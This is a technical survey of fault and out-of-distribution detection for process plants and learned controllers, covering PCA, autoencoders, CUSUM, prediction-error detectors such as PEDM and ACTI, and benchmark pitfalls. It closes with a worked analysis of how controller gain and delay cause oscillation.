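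A contribution plot shows which readings are unusual, but these may be effects of a fault rather than its cause. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) includes a plot for a simulated reactor whose cooling water arrives at a changed temperature. The tallest bar by far is for the cooling-water flow. That directs an engineer to the right part of the plant, but the control system adjusts this flow and probably changed it to compensate, correctly, for the new temperature.

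One very large contribution can also make the other bars in the chart too small to read. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec divide the plant into blocks that follow its flowsheet and control loops, scale each contribution by its block's alarm limit and cap the result at 1. A sensor contributing 50 times the limit no longer hides one contributing 1.2 times, and an engineer can follow the fault from one part of the plant to the next.

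### Autoencoders and curved relationships

PCA can represent only linear relationships, and plant relationships are often curved. For example, a fan's power draw rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so it draws about 42% of its full-speed power at three-quarters speed and 12.5% at half speed. A straight line through the half-speed and full-speed points would predict 56% at three-quarters speed. A linear monitor therefore has to treat errors of several percentage points as normal, and it can miss real faults of that size.

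An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs to a few numbers, called latent values, and then reconstructs the inputs from them. Engineers train it only on normal data. It can model curved relationships between the inputs, and its reconstruction error serves the same purpose as the squared prediction error. Engineers can also use T² to measure how far the latent values are from their usual range. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses both the reconstruction error and T².

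A variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent value instead of a single number. Its training penalises latent values that stray from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the training succeeds, Σ is close to the identity matrix and the squared Mahalanobis distance is close to the sum of the squared latent means. This makes it easier to set a threshold, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026) found that variational versions consistently did worse than ordinary autoencoders on real industrial machinery.

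More flexible models can also be less sensitive. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* (2025) found that a shift in the mean strongly affected PCA's score but had little consistent effect on that of the more flexible autoencoder. However, PCA's sensitivity could also lead to more false alarms.

### Results on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Many published detection rates come from one simulated plant. Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a model of a real Eastman Chemical process, with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. The usual dataset has 52 variables and about 20 programmed faults. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* fits each method to 500 normal samples and tests it on 960 for each fault, the first 160 of them normal. These are some of its results, converted from missed detections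 to the percentage of faulty samples that each method flagged:

| Fault | PCA | Autoencoder | PCA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of feed A | 99.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| 14: reactor cooling valve sticks | 99.9 | 99.3 | 1.3 |
| 4: reactor cooling water changes temperature | 49.6 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
| 5: condenser cooling water changes temperature | 27.6 | 26.5 | 0.6 |
| 16: unknown | 19.9 | 29.1 | 5.0 |
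| 3: feed D changes temperature | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 9: feed D temperature varies randomly | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 15: condenser cooling valve sticks | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

For fault 9, PCA flagged the same share of faulty samples as of normal ones, so its alarms did not distinguish the fault from normal operation. Faults 14 and 15 are both sticking cooling valves, but PCA detected fault 14 almost perfectly and nearly always missed fault 15. According to *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), PCA misses faults 9 and 15 because they, like fault 3, cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data.

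That paper follows what it calls the "common rule" of leaving these three faults out. The rule is defensible for comparing algorithms, but it raises the average detection rates. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection*, PCA flagged an average of 59% of faulty samples across all 21 faults, and the autoencoder flagged 57%. Without the three hard faults, PCA's average rises to 68%. *Explainability* (2021), which also omits them, reports 62% for T² and 75% for the squared prediction error with 15 components.

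Using recent history helps only partly. Dynamic PCA, as Pennington (2026) describes it, joins consecutive samples into a single input so the model can represent how readings follow one another. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that dynamic PCA does not significantly improve detection of the three hard faults. Accumulating small deviations over time detects them, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

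Results on this benchmark also vary a good deal with the set-up. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the simulator together and put a fault in only one. PCA missed every fault, while methods that allow for curvature caught some. In tests by Ammar Khodja and colleagues, even simple three-sigma limits on each sensor beat a version of PCA on all 17 faults, and on fault 5 their accuracy was 41% against 16%. However, the study gives no false-alarm rates, and three-sigma limits on 53 independent signals would flag at least one in 13% of normal samples. The study's best method on most faults was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one sensor from all the others.

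Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) give a stronger reason for caution in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*. They compared 27 neural-network detectors, including one they deliberately left untrained. The untrained detector came 11th with an F1 score of 0.933, and seven of the trained detectors had the same score to four decimal places. A detector that flagged every moment as a fault would get this score if faults filled seven-eighths of the test data, which may well explain the tie.

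### The drop on real equipment

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, repeated the exercise with 30 detectors on a small two-column distillation plant with 34 sensors and actuators at the Technical University of Munich. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, where no detector exceeded 0.718. The team knew when each fault started and ended, so they rule out poor labelling as the explanation. They point to faults that develop gradually, sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation, and feedback control that holds the measured quantities near their setpoints and pushes the fault's effects into flows and heating rates. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) also reports "very poor results" when methods that did well on the simulator were applied to real distillation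 data.

A detector's inputs should include the controller's outputs, as the Munich team recommends. This complicates detection when the controller is an AI, because those outputs are the AI's own decisions. If engineers fit the detector to data from years of PID or manual operation, the AI's ordinary behaviour can look out-of-distribution from the first day.

Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulator and on a sodium test facility, with false-alarm rates fixed in advance. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the facility too, but their detection rates differed between the two. A simulator can therefore help engineers choose a detector, but they have to measure the detector's performance again on the plant.

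The two studies differ on whether neural networks outperform classical methods. In the Munich tests, the best neural networks had a mean F1 of 0.624, against 0.562 for the best classical method, but on the sodium facility the neural detectors had the lowest detection rates. Blakely altered recorded data to imitate an attacker, so no controller could react and hide the disturbance. This may have made detection easier for the classical methods than it would be on a live plant. Real faults under closed-loop control probably resemble the Munich data more closely.

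### A distance threshold that switches controllers

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, use a distance to decide when to stop relying on a learned controller. They simulate a particle accelerator in which a reinforcement-learning controller sets the strength of the 22 magnets that focus the beam. The controller was trained with every magnet in a fixed position, so a magnet that shifts along the beamline creates conditions outside its training data.

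The fallback is extremum seeking, a method that varies the settings slightly, measures whether the beam improves and moves towards better values. It needs no model of the accelerator, but with 22 settings it can be slow and can get stuck at a mediocre result. To save time, it starts from the settings that the learned controller recommends, even though the reason for switching is that those recommendations are suspect.

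For the detector, Saxena and Scheinker generated 700,000 beam profiles by making random changes around one expert-tuned setting, and used 680,000 of them to train a variational autoencoder. A profile records the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, and the network compresses these 16,000 numbers to three. A version with two latent values reconstructed the profiles less accurately, and its latent values were far from normally distributed, which would have made the distance unreliable. The rule compares the squared distance with a threshold τ:

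D² ≤ τ: use the learned controller

D² > τ: use extremum seeking

The test used 8,192 normal profiles and 128 from a simulation in which one magnet gradually moved by a metre. Distances were mostly about 2–4 for normal profiles and rose to about 5–6 when the magnet had moved far. The network received only the beam profile, not the magnet's position, so the profile alone contained evidence of the drift.

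The paper does not test control performance after the switch, leaving the complete closed-loop test to future work. It also gives no value for τ and no rates of false or missed alarms. It therefore shows that the distance grows as the magnet drifts, but not that the switch would happen before the beam hits the pipe wall, or that extremum seeking would then recover the beam.

It is also unclear whether the plotted distances are squared, as in the formula, or plain. If the latent values follow a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 5 on the plain distance would flag about one normal profile in 65,000. The same threshold on the squared distance would flag 17% of them, which would make the rule nearly useless.

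The detector and the controller also had different training data. The detector's examples of normal operation came from one magnet setting with variations, whereas the controller trained on several beamline configurations with randomised starting beams. The rule could therefore switch off the controller in conditions that the controller handles well.

### When an unfamiliar state is harmless

A large distance means that the training data offer little support for the controller's next action, though the action may still be good. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) divides the Tennessee Eastman faults into those that the control system compensates well, those that it brings back under control, and those that need an operator. Ideally, a detector should respond to the last two groups, even though only the last needs an operator.

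New operating modes cause much of the difficulty. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one Tennessee Eastman mode may not work in another. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) trained one autoencoder on three product grades together and three others on one grade each. They then simulated changeovers without giving the detectors any signal that the grade had changed. The single-grade autoencoders flagged every changeover. In its worst case, the combined autoencoder flagged only two of nine runs, because the new state resembled its training data from another grade.

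Islam and Carden count the missing alarm as a blind spot, which is correct if the plant has drifted into making the wrong product. But if the AI controller was trained on all three grades and the operators ordered the change, no alarm is needed and the single-grade alarm is a nuisance. The detector therefore needs the plant's intended grade as an input.

Ageing equipment also shifts the data. As a heat exchanger fouls, the same feed needs more steam. In the two-flow example, suppose the steam reading at average feed rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month. After about 13 months, the offset alone brings D² to the limit of 9.2 (1.32²/0.19), even if the controller has coped well throughout. Refitting the detector every few months avoids this alarm, but a slow fault can then come to count as normal, much as the ten-hour attack on the SWaT water plant did.

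Plant readings are also autocorrelated: each one resembles the last. The 500 samples in the Tennessee Eastman training set cover only 25 hours. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.95, they estimate the mean about as well as 13 independent readings would (500 × 0.05/1.95), so a limit calculated for 500 independent readings is too tight. False alarms also come in runs, and a run of ten can amount to little more evidence than one unusual reading. Dynamic PCA models some of this dependence but needs two or three times as many inputs.

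### When a familiar state is unsafe

A small distance can be just as misleading. In the tank whose level sensor had drifted 10 points low, the screen showed 50% and the valve had moved from 40% to 36.5% open. If the valve position normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the level, that shift adds only (3.5/3)² ≈ 1.4 to D², so the data look ordinary even though the tank is 10 points closer to its high-level trip. A change that no instrument measures, such as an impurity in the feed, can raise D² even less.

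The controller can also be wrong about conditions that its training data cover thoroughly. The hotel building logs contained many hot rooms with open valves, but for some units the simulator still reproduced the wrong effect of opening a valve. A distance score would rate such a room as familiar because it measures how common a state is, not whether the controller's action suits it.

The distance also does not depend on what the plant does next, so it can miss a fault that changes how the plant responds. For example, if scale builds up in an outlet valve until each movement has half its former effect, the level, flow and valve position at any moment may still be a combination that appears thousands of times in the training data. Detecting the fault requires comparing a valve movement with the change in level that follows it.

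## Detecting that the plant responds differently from before

When the controller opens the tank's outlet valve by 5 percentage points for a minute, the level falls from 50% to 49% if the valve is clean, but only to 49.5% if scale has halved the valve's effect. The fault appears only in the transition, which is the state (the current readings), the action and the next state taken together.

Heat exchangers also respond differently once they foul. Deposits insulate the tubes, so the same increase in coolant flow removes less heat. *Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) describes fouling as a very common challenge. A worn valve linkage can also slip, so the valve moves less than commanded.

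Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two ways a learned controller can leave its training conditions. It can reach a state it rarely encountered in training, or the environment can start to respond differently. A distance score tests mainly for the first. For example, Saxena and Scheinker's rule for switching controllers in their accelerator checks the beam profile but not how the profile responds to a magnet setting.

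### Comparing each response with a prediction

A prediction-error detector starts with a model of the plant's normal response, which engineers fit to records from periods when the equipment worked properly. For the tank it might be

predicted change in level per minute = 0.1 × (F − 100) − 0.2 × (v − 40)

where F is the inflow in tonnes an hour and v is the valve opening in percent. For a whole unit, the model could be a neural network with dozens of inputs.

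The residual is the observed change minus the predicted one. Suppose the inflow rises to 102. A clean valve would need to be 41% open to hold the level steady, but the scaled valve needs to be 42% open, and the controller opens it that far automatically. The level stays at 50%, but the model predicts a fall of 0.2 points a minute at that opening, so the residual is +0.2.

Next, the detector divides the residual by its standard deviation, measured on normal runs not used to fit the model. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a residual of 0.2 points gives a scaled residual z of 1. With several sensors, the scaling can also account for correlations between their residuals, as the Mahalanobis distance does. A residual of one standard deviation is common in normal operation, so the detector combines several successive residuals before comparing the result with a threshold.

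This detector depends on the controller moving the valve. At an inflow of 100, the valve sits at 40% and the residual is zero, however badly scale affects its movement. The residual also doesn't identify the cause. An inflow meter that reads 2 tonnes an hour too low produces the same +0.2 as the scaled valve when it shows 102. Engineers can tell the two faults apart when the measured inflow drops to 98, because the scaled valve then gives a residual of −0.2 while the faulty meter still gives +0.2.

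### Accumulating small residuals with CUSUM

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations that persist:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero during normal operation, when z averages zero. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold, here 5. In the following run, the valve is at its normal position for three minutes and then at 42% from minute 4:

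| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at minute 12, though no single residual exceeds 2.1 standard deviations. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 940 minutes and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 minutes on average. An upper limit of three standard deviations on single residuals raises a false alarm about once every 740 minutes but takes 44 minutes on average to detect the same shift.

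A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects negative shifts. Both sums can miss the scaled valve if the inflow keeps moving above and below 100, because the residuals alternate in sign and cancel. Accumulating squared residuals avoids this but is somewhat less sensitive to a steady shift.

A moving average is an alternative to CUSUM. The mean of 20 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.22 (1/√20), so a shift of 1 is easy to detect. Plant residuals are usually autocorrelated, which weakens both methods and causes more false alarms than independent residuals would.

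CUSUM can also accumulate another detector's scores. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes DEXTER, a detector that calculates hundreds of statistics from each sensor's last ten readings. It scores them with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that need fewer splits to separate unusual points from the rest. The CUSUM version subtracts the average normal score from each new score before adding it to the sum. Its threshold is the value that the sum exceeded in only 1% of normal episodes (complete runs of the simulated task).

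A refinery doesn't run in episodes, so its engineers would have to choose a period to use instead, such as a day. A false-alarm target of 1% would then mean one false alarm in 100 days, and estimating the alarm threshold directly would take several hundred days of normal operation.

### When one-step prediction misses a fault

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), the best-known prediction-error detector for learned controllers. Several neural networks each predict a range of possible next states. The detector draws samples from all of them and scores each transition by the distance between the observed next state and the nearest sample. A naturally noisy process therefore doesn't score highly just because its next state is often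 far from the average prediction.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM on faults that develop over several steps. They added random noise throughout a run and then, at a random moment, made each noise value depend on an earlier one. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from faulty operation is higher than one from normal operation. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On a signal that contained only noise, PEDM scored 0.50 to 0.51 and DEXTER scored 0.83 to 0.89.

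The ranking reversed when the response to actions changed severely. When the team altered a simulated cart that balances a pole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and its CUSUM version raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. A plant could face both kinds of problem, such as a sensor that starts to drift and a valve that suddenly slips. The team suggests combining the two approaches.

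### Uncertainty without a prediction error

Some detectors measure a model's uncertainty instead of its error. In ensemble disagreement, engineers train several models of the plant on different random samples of the normal data. Where data are plentiful the models tend to agree, and where data are scarce they often differ. The score is the variance of their predictions:

disagreement = (1/M) Σ (ŝₘ − s̄)²

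Here ŝₘ is model m's prediction of the next state, s̄ is the average prediction, and the sum runs over M models.

The disagreement score does not use the state that actually follows. With the scaled valve at 42%, every model might predict a fall of about 0.2 points, because all of them were trained on data from the clean valve. They would then agree closely on a wrong prediction. Disagreement can therefore detect unfamiliar states, but it detects a changed response only if the change eventually takes the plant into an unfamiliar state.

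Policy uncertainty applies the same idea to the AI controller. UBOOD, an early detector of this kind, estimates how uncertain the controller is about its actions. One way it does this is to run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and measure how much the outputs vary. Prashant and colleagues tested it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its AUROC was 0.877 for unfamiliar states but 0.376 for changed physics, which means the estimated uncertainty tended to be higher in normal operation than after the change. In their three other environments, it detected changed physics better than chance (0.58 to 0.67), but still less well than unfamiliar states.

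Low policy uncertainty is not evidence that the valves and exchangers still work as they did in training, because the uncertainty can stay low as long as the controller receives ordinary readings.

### Conformal thresholds and their guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, provided that a new score from normal operation is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of new and earlier scores. For example, if engineers collect 99 normal scores and set the threshold at the 95th smallest, the next normal score has a 5% chance of exceeding it, because 5 of the 100 possible places are above the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model and any continuous distribution of scores.

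The assumption is that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Feedback can break this assumption because each action affects the next state, so successive scores are related. A calibration set from one quiet week may not represent the next month well. Gradual change breaks the assumption too. If the residuals are normally distributed and their spread grows by 50%, perhaps because winter weather disturbs the plant more, a two-sided threshold meant to flag 5% of normal readings will flag 19%.

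Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee only limits false alarms. It does not ensure that the detector will catch a given fault, because normal data contain no information about how a fault will score. Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed rate of true detections, but their calibration scores come only from the training environment.

The detector has five variational autoencoders, each of which learns to reconstruct the next state from the current one. With the confidence parameter δ set to 0.05, an error counts as normal only if it is below roughly the 5th percentile of normal errors, and the detector raises an alarm when none of the five errors meets this condition. A single autoencoder would flag about 95% of faulty transitions if their errors were at least as large as normal ones, but it would also flag 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five to reject a transition reduces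 false alarms, but the detector would still flag 77% of normal transitions if the five errors were independent (0.95⁵). This requirement also weakens the claimed guarantee, because all five autoencoders are less likely to reject a faulty transition than a single one is.

According to the paper, a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. The experimental results don't depend on the guarantee because they are measured by AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds. For changes to the environment, the detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, which was 0.015 to 0.114 higher than PEDM's in all four environments.

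The autoencoders receive the current and next states but not the action, because the controller's fixed policy determines the action from the current state. If engineers update an AI controller so that it acts differently in the same state, this detector could raise alarms even though the plant has not changed.

### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector's score can change during a run even when nothing is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) examines this problem by testing eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

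Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 1 to 4 in every normal run because landing is harder to predict than flying. If a researcher introduces a fault that has no effect partway through a run, every score after the fault will be higher than every score before it. Comparing the two sets of scores then gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0, even though the score rose just as it does in a normal run.

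Matched-time evaluation removes this error. It compares step 300 of the faulty run with step 300 of a fault-free run that started from the same random seed. A fault with no effect then gives identical scores and an AUROC of 0.5. One detector measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart (Lyapunov divergence). Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues matched the times. It had scored 0.81 on fault-free runs under the before-and-after method.

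PEDM had the best matched-time average, 0.874, but its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. The team had set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal runs, so faulty scores were usually higher than normal ones at the same moment but still below the threshold. When the craft's movements were suddenly scaled up, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm. A detector using simple statistics from a moving window took 27, with almost the same AUROC (0.90 against 0.93).

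Small changes in response were hard to detect at any threshold. PEDM's AUROC was 0.93 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.61 at 1.15 times. Fouling and wear often begin with changes closer in size to the smaller one.

CUSUM averaged 0.495, about the same as chance, and was not the best detector even for gradual drift, which it seems well suited to detect. This result doesn't count against the tank calculation above, because CUSUM's usefulness depends on the quantity it accumulates. A sum of raw position or speed will change during any landing, whereas the tank's CUSUM accumulates errors from a model that already accounts for the valve and the inflow.

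Engineers can use a plant simulator to repeat a run without the fault. On a real plant, where they can't repeat the run, they can compare the suspected fault with a normal period at the same feed rate, product grade and air temperature, though the match will be less exact. For a batch process, they can compare the same stage of different batches.

### Fifteen detectors in six simulated environments

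The same team published a larger comparison in November 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested fifteen detectors on LunarLander, a swinging two-link arm, three simulated robots and the game Breakout. They trained ten controllers in each environment and treated each controller, not each run, as an independent observation. They chose the severity of the faults before seeing any detector's results.

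The paper's own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds set to catch 95% of faulty steps, ACTI flagged 12.8% of normal steps and PEDM flagged 22.0%. On a plant with one reading a minute, 12.8% would mean about 184 false alarms a day, so the plant would need a stricter threshold or a rule that requires several alarms in succession.

ACTI uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other infers the current state from the next state and action. Subtracting their log-likelihoods was meant to cancel any difficulty common to both predictions, leaving only what is abnormal. ACTI scores each step by comparing this difference with its normal value at that step of the run, then averages the last 20 scores.

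Mittag and colleagues measured the contribution of each part, the first two at medium severity and the others across all severities:

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 scores instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Use a normal value for each step instead of one overall | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Include the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
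| Add the backward model | −0.002 (not significant) | 2.2 steps longer |

The backward model, the detector's most original feature, did not improve detection, and the team recommends the version without it. That version is essentially the method described for the tank. It predicts the next state, scales the error, smooths it and applies a threshold. The smoothing, which is ordinary averaging, was the most useful step.

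The gain from including the action is small partly because these controllers nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the current state already contains most of the information the action would add. The action may matter more on a plant where operators or backup controllers sometimes take over, because they act differently from the AI. Comparing each state with the next still seems useful. The version of ACTI without actions does this and scored 0.949, while the Mahalanobis distance, which scores states alone, reached 0.827.

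The headline figures cover only the four faults that the team could apply reliably in all six environments. Three of them (added noise, missing readings and a sudden shift in all readings) alter the recorded data after the run has finished, so the controller never reacts to them. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affects the simulated equipment. Changes in how the equipment responds appear in a separate set of results, for LunarLander, the two-link arm and Breakout. These are some of the AUROC values:

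| Environment | Change in response | ACTI | PEDM | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Sudden scaling of every movement | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| LunarLander | Gradual scaling | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Two-link arm | Sudden scaling of every movement | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Two-link arm | Weaker response to one action | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Breakout | Gradual scaling | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
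| Breakout | Weaker response to one action | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

In LunarLander and the two-link arm, the distance score was barely better than chance, as the scaled-valve example suggests. The prediction-based detectors did better, but their results varied widely. ACTI's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.89 when the response to one action was weakened, which is the change most similar to the scaled valve. Ensemble disagreement scored only 0.54 and 0.53 on the two LunarLander changes, which is consistent with it ignoring the observed next state.

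ACTI raised its first alarm after 11.1 steps on average, and PEDM after 12.5, much sooner than in the earlier test. Both the faults and the threshold were different, and the threshold now allowed alarms on about 5% of normal steps. The short delays are weaker evidence of good detection than they appear, because a detector that raised independent random alarms at that rate would raise its first alarm about 20 steps after each fault, on average.

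The team repeated its check on fault-free runs, labelling the later part of each as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, still appeared to detect a fault. In an early trial that compared scores before and after the fault, including actions had seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, nine times the eventual gain.

### A detector with two statistics

DEEDEE, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) present in *DEEDEE*, replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how closely the latest reading resembles the earlier ones in the window:

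similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the others, and s and σ are tuning constants. The mean responds to changes in the signal's level, and the similarity responds to changes in its short-term shape. Each sensor has its own isolation forest, which converts the mean and similarity into a score.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that their detector needs about 600 times less computation than DEXTER, with an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points. Training took 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The faster computation matters little for a plant that takes a reading every few seconds, but a detector with two statistics is easier for an engineer to inspect.

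DEEDEE was good at detecting correlated noise, with an AUROC of up to 0.96 on the pole-balancing cart. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it was much weaker than PEDM at detecting some severe changes in response. With severe noise added to the arm's actions, for example, DEEDEE scored 0.65 and PEDM 0.99. DEEDEE does not use the action, so it would probably miss the scaled valve as well. A steady level of 50% with the valve at 42% is normal when the inflow is 104 but wrong when it is 102, and only a check that relates the valve to the inflow can detect the difference.

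DEEDEE's evaluation labels the steps before the fault as normal and those after it as faulty within the same run, the same comparison that made the earlier tests' results misleading. The fault's timing may limit the error, but without matched times it is unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting faults. Prashant and colleagues used separate unaltered runs to measure false alarms, which avoids part of this problem. The November comparison includes neither DEEDEE nor their autoencoder detector, so its figure of 0.958 doesn't show that ACTI is better than either.

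### From games and robots to process plants

These comparisons used simulated games, robots and balancing problems, where an action usually has a visible effect by the next step. In a plant, the effect can take minutes to appear. Even in the tank, if the detector samples every ten seconds instead of every minute, the scaled valve at 42% produces a residual of only 0.03 points per step, which is hard to detect when measurement noise is 0.2 points. Predicting ten minutes ahead gives a difference of 2 points, though model errors accumulate over that time. Prashant and colleagues similarly suggest that predicting two steps ahead instead of one improves accuracy but delays detection, and may be necessary where single steps change too little.

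Process engineers call the general problem model-plant mismatch. *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (2025) cites methods for detecting it in ordinary closed loops and in model predictive control (MPC), the main form of advanced process control. It also affects learned controllers. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained on a model of a chemical reactor can be suboptimal on the real process, and proposes retraining it with process data. Retraining may restore performance, but plant staff still have to decide whether to trust the controller in the meantime.

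In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) monitor statistics of an MPC system's performance and adapt the controller only when performance deteriorates. This avoids unnecessary changes to a controller that is still performing well, which a test of the plant's response alone could trigger. They tested the method on a detailed simulation of a district heating system.

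However, good performance can hide a changed response. The controller with the scaled valve holds the level at exactly 50%, so a monitor that tracks only the level would miss the fault. In the simple tank model, a fully open clean valve can lower the level by 12 points a minute, but the scaled valve can lower it by only 6. If a surge of feed would raise the level by 8 points a minute, the clean valve can stop the rise. With the scaled valve fully open, the level still rises by 2 points a minute and reaches the 90% trip in 20 minutes. The CUSUM run above detected the same fault while the level was still at its setpoint.

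## How an AI controller makes a process oscillate

Suppose engineers train an AI controller to regulate the level in a tank while mineral scale is halving the effect of the outlet valve. The controller learns to move the valve twice as far as it would need to move a clean one. After maintenance staff clean the valve, every correction is twice as strong as it should be, and the level may begin to swing. This can happen even though the valve, the sensor and the software all work properly, because the fault is in how they interact.

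### Gain and delay

In one example process, heat passes from steam into a metal wall, then into a liquid, and then into a temperature probe. Each stage closes 63% of the gap to a steady input in one minute, and opening the steam valve by 1 percentage point eventually raises the temperature by 1°C. Engineers write this process as 1/(s+1)³, where time is in minutes and s stands for the rate of change.

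If the valve swings regularly, the temperature swings too, but later and by less. At a frequency of ω radians a minute, the temperature lags by 3·arctan(ω), and its swing is 1/(1+ω²)^1.5 times the size of the valve's. At ω = √3, a period of 3.63 minutes, the lag is exactly half a cycle and the swing is one-eighth of the valve's. A proportional controller closes the valve when the temperature is high, but a correction that takes effect half a cycle late adds to the swing. With a gain of 8, the controller exactly offsets the process's eightfold reduction of the swing, so the oscillation continues indefinitely.

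This gain of 8 is the ultimate gain, and 3.63 minutes is the ultimate period. *PID Design*, a textbook chapter that works through the same process, gives a tuning rule that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, in which the engineer raises the gain until the process oscillates and then halves it. For this process, the rule gives a gain of 4, at which the oscillations die out.

Three margins describe how far this loop is from trouble. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, here 2. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a swing travels once round the loop and returns at its original size. At a gain of 4 that frequency is 1.23 radians a minute and the process lags by 153°, which leaves 27° before the half-cycle point. The delay margin expresses the same allowance as time:

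delay margin = phase margin in radians / frequency = 0.474 / 1.23 ≈ 0.38 minutes

That is 23 seconds. Higher gain and longer delay use up the same reserve:

| Gain | Added delay | What a swing does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | dies out |
| 8 | none | continues, with a period of 3.6 minutes |
| 4 | 12 seconds | dies out, but a 29% rise in gain would sustain it |
| 4 | 23 seconds | continues, with a period of 5.1 minutes |
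| 4 | 30 seconds | grows |

An AI controller on a separate computer can easily add 30 seconds of delay to the control loop. If it acts every 30 seconds and holds its output in between, the hold adds about 15 seconds on average, and the historian and network might add another 15. This delay can make the loop oscillate at a gain that would be stable if the controller ran inside the DCS and acted every second.

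Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* suggests a gain margin of 2 to 4 and a phase margin of 45° to 60°. O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°. A gain of 4 does not fully meet either recommendation. Lowering it to 2.2 would give a gain margin of 3.6, a phase margin of 60° and a delay margin of 75 seconds. It would also make control less accurate, because proportional control alone leaves 1/(1 + gain) of a steady disturbance uncorrected, which is 20% at a gain of 4 and 31% at 2.2. Training that rewards a controller only for keeping errors small therefore pushes it towards higher gain and smaller margins.

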